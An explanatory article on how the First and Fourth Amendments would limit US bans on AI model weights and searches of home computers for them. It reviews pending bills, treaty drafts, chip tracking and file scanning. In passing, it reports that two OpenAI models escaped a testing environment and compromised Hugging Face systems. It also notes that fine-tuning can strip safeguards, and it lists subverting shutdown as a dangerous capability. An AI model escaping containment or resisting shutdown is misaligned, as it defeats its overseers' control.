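# Searching Private Computers for Banned AI Models: Free Speech and Privacy Limits in United States Law

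## What is a ban on AI models, and which parts of the Constitution does it touch?

A ban on AI models is a law that forbids people to make, share, keep or use certain AI systems, usually because lawmakers think those systems could help someone cause a catastrophe or could escape human control. Such laws are still mostly proposals in the United States. Bills and treaty drafts from 2025 and 2026 would restrict some models, and some of these proposals would let officials inspect the hardware that runs them. The most relevant parts of the Constitution are the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and the Fourth, which limits government searches. Both are relevant because a model is a file that people can copy and keep at home.

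### The model as a file

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and internet policy, explained in a July 2024 report on open models that the weights determine how a model behaves. The architecture (the layout of the calculation) and other factors also matter, but the weights hold the results of training. Someone who has the weights and the accompanying code can run the model without asking its maker.

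Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the model examples, which for a large language model means text cut into trillions of fragments, and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. Running the model, or inference, applies the weights to a new input and returns a result, leaving the weights unchanged. Training a leading model from scratch takes a data centre, but running a finished one takes much less computing power, and a home computer is enough for small models.

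The leading American labs have traditionally kept their weights private (Vagle 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). They run the models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers never receive the weights. The developer of an open-weight model instead posts the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. On Hugging Face, a site where people share models, Kimi K3 is a folder of 118 files. The weights are in 96 of them, most about 17 GB each, and can be copied like any other large files.

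Nobody can recall such a file, because even if the developer takes the weights down from the site, people who have already downloaded them can pass them on by other means, as NTIA pointed out. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a protocol that lets users send pieces of a file to one another without any single party in control. Users can also change their copies. They can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on new data), merge it with another or compress it, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards its maker built in. Microsoft (2026), in a letter that otherwise favours open weights, accepted that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Anyone enforcing a law against a model already in circulation would therefore face an unknown number of copies in unknown places. NTIA concluded that limits on availability work best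 on models that developers have not yet widely released.

### How big the files are

The size of a model's file largely determines who can use it. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026), a study that ran open models on local machines, gives a rule of thumb for the size: multiply the number of parameters by the bits used to store each one. Developers typically distribute weights at 16 bits. Quantisation, which rounds each weight to a coarser scale, can reduce that to 4. There are 8 bits in a byte, so a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits takes 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 GB.

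| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each | What can run the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A workstation with about 48 GB of graphics memory |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |

Real files are somewhat larger. An 8-billion-class model in *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) took 5.1 to 5.4 GB of memory at 4 bits. This is partly because the model has more than 8 billion parameters (it took 17.5 GB at 16 bits, not 16) and partly because developers commonly keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. The rounding reduces quality less than one might expect. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models in which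 4-bit weights rivalled 8-bit formats in many settings. By its figures, a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two 80 GB data-centre chips at 16 bits but only one at 4 bits.

Many home gaming PCs can run the small model. In Steam's survey of its users' gaming PCs, 16 GB had become the most common amount of graphics memory by July 2026, at 25.9%, though HotHardware suspects that machines whose graphics chips share the main memory inflate the figure. For the middle tier, *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a system that ran 4-bit models on a single machine with about 48 GB, using consumer-grade cards. The weights of a trillion-parameter model alone would fill more than six 80 GB chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes 1.56 TB even at 4 bits. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s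 open weights are here*.

Storing a model takes much less hardware than running it, though. Those 1.56 TB fit on an ordinary 2 TB external drive, so a person can possess a model that she cannot run at home.

Models that run on home computers are also not very far behind those that run in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models of any size have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If the home-computer lag holds, a ban based on what models can do would cover models on home computers perhaps a year after it first covered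 those at the leading labs.

### One hobbyist and five prohibitions

A hypothetical hobbyist downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, a file of about 5 GB, to her desktop computer at home. She runs it offline to help her write code and short stories. She has not altered it, and nobody else uses it. Congress later bans the model. How the ban affects her depends on whether it forbids training, publishing, downloading, possessing or running the model.

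A ban on **training** would apply to the developer but not to a person who has a copy of the model, at least until she fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, but it takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch, so a careful statute would have to say whether the ban covers it.

A ban on **publishing** would also fall mainly on the developer and on sites that host the file. Someone who downloaded the model would break it by sharing her copy, which BitTorrent software does by default during the download. A legislature could also restrict letting outsiders use a model over the internet without giving them the weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government might constrain dangerous AI, treats approval for training, for releasing weights and for offering access over the internet as three separate requirements.

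**Downloading** is a single event, and the hobbyist did it before the law existed. The Constitution forbids criminal punishment for an act that was lawful when the person did it, so a download ban would apply to people who download the model later, but not to her earlier download. **Possession** continues for as long as the file is on her disk. Unless she deleted the file, a possession ban could therefore apply to her from the day it took effect, even if she never opened the file again.

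A ban on **running** the model would let her keep the file but not use it. Very little of that use would be visible from outside her house. NTIA noted that people who run models on their own machines need not share any data with the developer, which helps confidentiality but makes misuse harder to monitor.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the current policy fight as one over who may build, copy and distribute AI. Large-scale training needs a data centre, and publication is public. Possession and private use are harder to police because the best evidence of them is on the owner's own computer.

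### Speech and the levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts hold the states to the same limit. Speech includes painting, photography, music and drama as well as words. The government has more leeway to regulate speech when the rule does not depend on what the speech is about. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* (2023) gives the example that a city may limit the volume of amplified outdoor music, but not of one genre only. Lawyers call the general noise limit content-neutral and the rule against one genre content-based.

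Courts then decide how strong a reason the government needs, which depends on the kind of law. According to *Freedom of Speech*, a Congressional Research Service overview, laws that single out a subject, topic or viewpoint typically get strict scrutiny. To pass, such a law must achieve a compelling government interest in the least restrictive way possible, according to a glossary of First Amendment terms from Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU). Courts typically apply intermediate scrutiny, which is milder, to content-neutral laws. The government then needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. Laws that do not restrict speech at all generally face only rational basis review, which requires little more than a sensible connection to a legitimate aim.

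The choice of test matters greatly to the hobbyist. Under strict scrutiny, a court would ask whether a less restrictive measure, such as punishing people who misuse the model, would protect the public as effectively as taking it from everyone. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would not have to choose the least restrictive measure, provided its choice did not needlessly restrict much speech. Under rational basis review, she would almost certainly lose. Which test applies depends first on whether weights are speech, and lawyers disagree about that. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, class sharing them as conduct, while Vagle calls the matter unclear.

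### Searches, warrants and probable cause

The Fourth Amendment protects people and their "houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures by the government (Justia, *Fourth Amendment of the U.S. Constitution*). Justia's *Scope of the Amendment* quotes the Supreme Court describing the amendment as largely a reaction to searches without warrants and to the general warrants British officers used in the American colonies, which let them search widely without naming what they were after. The amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, and searching a private home without a warrant is usually unreasonable.

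A warrant is a judge's written order that authorises officers to search a place, seize things or arrest someone. The Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution lists three requirements: probable cause, a sworn statement in support, and a particular description of the place to search and the things to seize. The legal site FindLaw describes probable cause as "a certain level of suspicion of criminal activity". In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described it a little more exactly, as a fair probability that officers will find contraband or evidence of a crime in a particular place. The particular description keeps officers from rummaging. Justia's *Particularity* explains that they should look only where the described items could be.

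To search the hobbyist's computer for the banned model, agents would need facts that point to her and to that machine. Knowing that many thousands of people downloaded the model before the ban would not be enough. But the warrant rule has numerous exceptions, as FindLaw warns, and much of the argument about inspecting for AI models is about whether one of them applies.

### Whether to forbid, and how to look

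A ban on models thus raises two questions. The first is whether the government may forbid the models at all, which is mainly a First Amendment matter. The second is how the government may look for them, which is mainly a Fourth Amendment matter. The government can win on one question and lose on the other. Nobody has a constitutional right to possess heroin, and possessing it is illegal, yet police still normally need a warrant to search a house for it. And if a court held that the hobbyist has a right to keep her model, there would be no offence to investigate, even if the agents had drafted their warrant carefully.

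The First and Fourth Amendments overlap when officers want to seize books or other items that the First Amendment may protect. The Supreme Court holds these seizures to stricter standards than usual. Justia's *First Amendment Bearing on Probable Cause and Particularity* puts the minimum at a warrant, with further safeguards possible for large seizures, and cites *Marcus v. Search Warrant* (1961), in which police had seized 11,000 copies of various publications. If weights count as speech, both the ban and the search for the hobbyist's copy become harder to justify.

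No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights or how the Fourth Amendment applies to a search for banned ones. Mark and Scher call First Amendment protection for software and for the development of language models an open legal question. The closest case concerned a model's output rather than its weights. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face that issue said at an early stage that it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and the case then settled. On searches, lawyers have to reason from cases about other things that are illegal to possess, such as drugs and child sexual abuse images.

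## Which proposals would restrict AI models, and what inspections do they allow?

No federal law in the United States forbids private individuals from having an AI model. Most of the bills before Congress in 2026 would regulate the companies that build the largest models, and none expressly authorises officials to search home computers for AI models. Two proposals carry prison terms and could apply to individuals: a ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026, and a 2025 bill against Chinese AI from Senator Josh Hawley. Neither is law as of early December 2026. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

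### Prison for building superintelligence

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to permanently ban any person or company from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their bill, defines the term in two ways. An AI system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which under this definition includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

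The words about easy modification matter most for open-weight models. A developer might publish a model that falls short of the definition, and other people might then find an easy way to fine-tune it so that it qualifies. The original model and every unaltered copy would then arguably have been a superintelligence from the start. It is unclear how far a court would accept such a loose definition in a criminal law.

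Products already on sale may come close to meeting the first definition. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If the ban covered Astra, it could also cover some hobbyists' files perhaps a year later, given the lag Epoch AI estimated.

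Sanders and Casar would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Their summary gives no threshold for "advanced", so it is unclear whether the pause would cover fine-tuning a small model on a desktop computer. The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems (the most capable ones) throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

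A person who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

Of the five acts a ban might cover, "develop" plainly includes training, and "deploy" most naturally means publishing a model or offering access to it. Whether running a model alone at home counts as deployment would depend on the bill's definition. The summary does not list possession as a forbidden act. But an agency required to supervise the destruction of these systems could hardly let owners keep copies, and it would need some way to find them. Sanders and Casar list monitoring as a task but do not set out any power to enter premises or examine equipment.

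Those details were not settled when Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders called the bill "forthcoming" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios reported that the full text was not yet out. Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that senators expected neither this bill nor two other AI bills to advance in that Congress, and there was no timetable for a vote on any of them.

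### Orders to switch a model off

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require companies to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use those means if the model might cause catastrophic harm. The bill would not forbid any of the five acts in advance. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face.

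The bill would apply to few companies. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news story on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, it would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Regulators could first slow a model or limit access to it, and later suspend it or order a complete shutdown. Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it disobeyed an emergency shutdown order.

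For inspections, the bill relies on companies to report certain incidents to the department and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, so that investigators could work out what had happened. A company would therefore have to keep a dangerous model after an incident, which a possession ban would prohibit.

A shutdown order works well for a model that runs only on its maker's servers, but poorly for an open-weight model, which other people can download and run. If the duty to shut down "the system" extends to downloaded copies, a covered company that published weights could not comply, so no covered company could lawfully publish them. If the duty covers only the company's own servers, publishing weights stays lawful, but downloaded copies could keep running after an order. Under either reading, the Act would not cover a hobbyist with a model on her desktop, because she is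 not a company with $500 million in revenue.

A kill switch has support in both parties. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own kill switch bill in September. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The executive branch has also done something similar without a new statute. Lieu pointed out that the Commerce Department had used export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

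### Permission to release

Several bills would involve the government before a model reaches the public. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison from 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) single out three as serious: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

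The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is the clearest example of licensing among the three. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors have published for comment but not introduced. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026 and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier labs, set civil penalties, and create emergency authority to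 stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues add that the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Having evaluators work inside a company is a more intrusive form of inspection than anything in the Kill Switch Act. But the evaluators would work on the premises of firms that build frontier models, and nothing in the announcement suggests they would go anywhere else.

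Critics of the SAFE AI Act say it would amount to a licence for publishing weights. Taken literally, that complaint fits Schiff's MONITOR Act better, because it explicitly requires approval, while Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as giving a power to intervene in emergencies. But the critics have a point about open-weight models. An order to stop a closed model works at any time, but an order to stop an open-weight model does little after publication, so an agency would have to use its emergency power before then for it to have much effect. Knowing this, a prudent developer would ask the agency before publishing. How close that comes to a licence depends on how often the agency objects and whether the developer may publish while waiting for an answer.

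According to Hashim and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and would set no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, traces it to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the draft's part on frontier oversight on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared. Trahan has since revised the bill.

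An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban developers from deploying a model unless they comply with a Department of Energy testing programme. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by the security firm ObjectSecurity. To examine a model, the department could demand its weights, code and training data from the developer. The department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the bill text on congress.wiki. The bill has not become law.

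Senate leaders have also been working on a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a negotiators' draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, Hashim and Irwin judged that a deal on a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was still a long way off.

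### Would Hawley's bill jail people for downloading DeepSeek?

Unlike the bills discussed so far, Hawley's other AI bill might punish people for downloading a model. He introduced it, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, in January 2025, just after a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused American technology stocks to fall. Journalists soon reported that the bill would send people to prison for downloading the DeepSeek model.

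The bill would forbid "importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It does not mention downloading, so whether the ban covers a person who downloads a file depends on whether that counts as importing it. The bill would also forbid Americans to export AI technology to China or do AI research there. It borrows its penalties from the Export Control Reform Act, under which wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

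Downloading a model from abroad may well count as importing it under Hawley's bill. Intellectual property is intangible, so a ban on importing it makes little sense if it covers only physical goods, and American export rules already treat sending software abroad over the internet as an export. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), however, a federal appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" did not cover digital models of patients' teeth that a company in Pakistan had sent to Texas over the internet. But the court was interpreting the word "articles", and Hawley's bill uses broader terms.

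Even on the broad reading, the bill would not cover many downloads. Hugging Face is an American company, and a person who downloads a Chinese model from a server in Virginia does not import it, because whoever put it on that server already did. The word "wilfully" also protects people who do not know that they are breaking the law. And the bill does not make it a crime to possess or run a Chinese model, so someone who downloaded DeepSeek before the law took effect could keep it. The reports were right that some people could face prison for downloading a Chinese model, but wrong to suggest that the bill plainly makes every download a crime. The bill does not authorize inspections of home computers, and it has not become law.

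Governments have been more willing to restrict what runs on their own computers than on private ones. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and members of Congress proposed the same for federal devices. These rules raise few of the problems of a general ban because the government is inspecting equipment it owns.

The wider argument returned in July 2026, around the time Kimi K3 came out. According to *ai safety*, a series of posts by Masnick on the website Techdirt, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting Chinese open-weight models in general. Much of the industry signed an open letter against the idea, organised by the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had made the news. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign but said that it too opposed a ban. Masnick did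 not believe this and accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

This policy debate had no agreed text, so there is no list of forbidden acts or penalties to examine. But its outcome matters a great deal to people who run models at home, because many of the best models they can download are Chinese. A rule against publishing or hosting them in the United States would cut off the supply without affecting existing copies. A rule against using them would be much harder to enforce, like any rule about what people do privately on their own computers.

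### Inspectors in data centres

The clearest inspection power in any of the American bills is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and it does not concern models as files. Sanders introduced the bill in March, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passes further laws, including one requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before release.

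The Secretary of Energy could check compliance by issuing subpoenas (legal orders to hand over information), requiring written answers to questions and conducting inspections. The secretary could also make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison term. It has no provisions on warrants or on what happens if an owner refuses to let the inspectors in.

A site counts as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling. Many gaming PCs have liquid cooling, but it would take about 20,000 of them, each drawing a kilowatt, to reach 20 megawatts. A site also counts if it is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", a test with no numerical threshold. One person running one model on a desktop is not operating at scale in any ordinary sense, but it is less clear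 whether a university laboratory or a small company with a room full of servers would be.

The bill would let existing data centres keep running and would not restrict existing models. It would not directly restrict any of the five acts, but without new data centres, training ever larger models would become much harder.

### Two private plans that count chips

Two groups outside government have made far more detailed proposals than Congress for stopping dangerous AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere and require developers to get approval for training between 10^22 and 10^24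 FLOP. It would also restrict some kinds of AI research.

A standard approximation makes these limits easier to picture. Training takes about 6 operations for each parameter and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

That falls below the ban but well inside the range that needs approval. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and would be illegal. A hobbyist who fine-tunes her 8-billion-parameter model at home on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of a hundred books, uses about 5 × 10^17 operations, around 1/20,000 of the level at which she would need approval. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold of 10^26 is a hundred times higher than the level at which MIRI would ban training.

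Officials cannot see how many operations someone has performed, so MIRI's draft also controls the hardware. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training uses 40% of that, a typical share, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

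Enforcement of the outright ban therefore relies mainly on the hardware rule, because a group that stays under 16 chips cannot train a forbidden model in any useful time. The approval rule is weaker. In under three weeks, the same group could train a model that needs approval, using a building that nobody monitors. Officials would have to rely on the group to ask for approval, or on somebody to report it.

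In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100 chips with 80 GB each. Running a large model depends on memory at least as much as on speed, so without this limit a person could gather slower chips with plenty of memory and stay within the computing limit. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, would not fit, but models of 8 or 70 billion parameters would fit easily, so the limit would not restrict home use of small models.

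For undeclared sites, the draft provides challenge inspections like those in arms-control treaties, in which inspectors visit a place because someone suspects that it breaks the rules. In principle, they could inspect a private building, including a house, if they had reason to think that it held a hidden cluster. But they would be looking for a large stack of expensive chips, not a file. People who have studied such plans disagree sharply over whether they would lead to mass surveillance.

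An agreement of this kind would bind governments. United States courts could not imprison anyone under it unless Congress passed a statute setting out offences and penalties. No government has adopted the draft.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a proposal called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The plan would have governments register chips and data centres. It would also end the training of new open-weight models, presumably because governments can supervise only closed models after release. MIRI's training limits, by contrast, apply whether or not a developer intends to publish the model.

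Plan A would apply only to new open-weight models, so people could keep using the ones they already had, which would slowly become outdated. This avoids the hardest enforcement problem, because nobody would need to search for old copies. However, a dangerous open model released before the rules began would stay in circulation. Like MIRI's draft, Plan A has no legal force.

### A possession offence in Britain

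In February 2025 the British government announced an offence aimed at AI tools for producing sexual images of children, and put it in the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill would make it a crime to possess, make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse), punishable by up to five years in prison. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and it was before the House of Lords at the end of that year.

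The offence covers programs and information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include a file of model weights, but only if they were "made or adapted" for creating abuse images or for helping someone create them. A version of a model that someone has fine-tuned on abuse images is covered, but a general image model that a criminal could misuse is not. Prosecutors would have to prove what the model was for, perhaps from its training data, its name or the forum where people traded it. They would not have to measure how capable it is or how much computing power went into training it.

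Sanders and Casar would restrict models based on capability, and MIRI would restrict them based on computing power. Either approach can cover a model whose maker and owner have no bad intentions. The British offence would rarely do that, but it would also do little to address Sanders and MIRI's concern that a model built for ordinary work could turn out to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

Britain's example also suggests that a possession offence tends to bring inspection powers and exemptions with it. Alongside the ban, the government announced that border officers could require anyone they reasonably suspected of posing a sexual risk to children to unlock their phones and computers for inspection. In November 2025 it proposed an exemption for authorised testers. Without one, a charity or AI company that checked whether a model could produce abuse images risked breaking the law by making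 them. An American possession ban on dangerous models would need similar exemptions for safety researchers, who have to hold the models they study.

Congress has shown more interest in regulating how people use AI tools than in restricting the tools themselves. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of bills, includes the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would forbid people to use AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. A law of that kind would make the fraud a crime without banning the software.

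### No express power to search homes

None of the American texts described here expressly authorises officials to search a home computer for an AI model. Sanders and Casar's summary of the superintelligence ban includes no such power, but the text of the bill could add one. The inspection powers in the American bills concern AI companies and data centres.

A law with no inspection provisions can still lead to a search of someone's home if it creates a crime that an individual can commit, because federal judges can already issue warrants to search for contraband or evidence of a crime. If Hawley's bill passed, agents with probable cause could ask for a warrant to search the computer of someone they suspected of importing a Chinese model. Under the superintelligence ban, they could do the same to someone they suspected of building a forbidden system. The Kill Switch Act would not give them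 grounds for such a warrant, because it relies on civil fines and creates no crime.

| Proposal | Acts restricted | Who is bound | Penalty | Inspection power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training and publishing; perhaps running | Everyone | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Agency monitors frontier systems and supervises destruction; no stated power of entry | Announced September 2026 |
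| AI Kill Switch Act | Running and offering access, after an order | Largest AI companies | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order | Incident reports and preserved records | Introduced July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Release of models the government blocks | Frontier developers | Civil penalties | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Release without federal testing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day | Department of Energy can demand weights, code and data | Introduced September 2025 |
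| Hawley's bill on Chinese AI | Importing, which may include downloading | Everyone | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million for wilful violations | None for home computers | Introduced January 2025 |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | None directly; stops construction and upgrades | Builders and owners of AI data centres | No fine or prison term; permits may depend on compliance | Subpoenas, written questions and inspections | In committee since March 2026 |
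| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^22 without approval | Governments, which would bind their citizens | Left to national law | Monitored facilities above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB; challenge inspections | Private draft; no government has adopted it |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Training new open-weight models | Developers and owners of chips, if governments adopt it | Left to national law | Registers of chips and data centres | Private plan, July 2026 |
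| British offence on CSA image-generators | Making, adapting, possessing and supplying | Everyone | Up to 5 years in prison | Ordinary police powers; device checks at the border | Before the House of Lords at the end of 2025 |

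## Would enforcing a ban mean looking inside home computers?

The answer depends mostly on which act the law forbids. Officials can enforce a limit on training without searching homes, because training a leading model takes a data centre. But the evidence that someone has broken a possession ban is on that person's disk. People who argue about "AI surveillance" are often thinking of different rules. This difference between the two bans may shrink over time, because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper.

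### Looking for chips

Most published enforcement plans target hardware, which is bulky and costly and comes from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that governments could track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

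Sales records show who bought a chip, though not always where it is now. Of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It has located the buildings that hold about 15% of the total, though it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a fuller search.

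A chip could also report its location. In one common design, it answers a coded message from a server at a known place, and the delay in its reply shows the maximum distance between them. This reveals roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, current AI chips lack this feature. Owners would have to install an update, and they could refuse. The paper suggests bundling the tracking with security patches that owners already want.

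Inspectors who enter a building can tell at once from the racks and cooling equipment whether it is a data centre. To find out what the chips are doing, they have to use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether the results match.

The difficult part is finding undeclared sites. Satellites can pick out large data centres by their cooling equipment, and electricity companies can see a heavy load that never drops at night. Both signs are weaker at smaller sites. An image classifier by the AI researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that. The descriptions of the three largest sizes below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the dates show when governments would register clusters of each size under MIRI's plan.

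| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an oddly small building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Little; it fits in a 12-metre container | Day 100 |
| 16 | About 16 kW | Little; two servers of eight chips each | Year 2 |
| 1 | About 1 kW | Nothing | Never |

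A single H100 would need about 32 years to complete a training run that MIRI would prohibit, even on MIRI's optimistic assumptions about the chip's speed, so there is little reason to look for single chips. MIRI considers none of the detection methods it lists even somewhat useful for one chip. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming cards from their study. A home computer draws a few hundred watts when running a model, about as much as when running a game, so no one could tell the two apart from an electricity meter.

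These methods suit a limit on training. None of them would find the hobbyist's 5 GB file.

### Looking for files

Download logs are the closest investigators can get to finding a model file without searching the computer itself. A site such as Hugging Face can record which account or internet address downloaded a model, and when. But people in a household or office often share one address, and a log cannot show whether the person kept the file. A download made before the ban would also have been lawful.

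Client-side scanning would use software on each computer to calculate a fingerprint for every file, a short code that is always the same for the same file, and compare it with a list of fingerprints of banned models. The software would not need to send the owner's other files to anyone. In August 2021, Apple announced a system of this sort to check photos against known images of child abuse before they went to its cloud storage. Security researchers objected that governments could demand that Apple add other material to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

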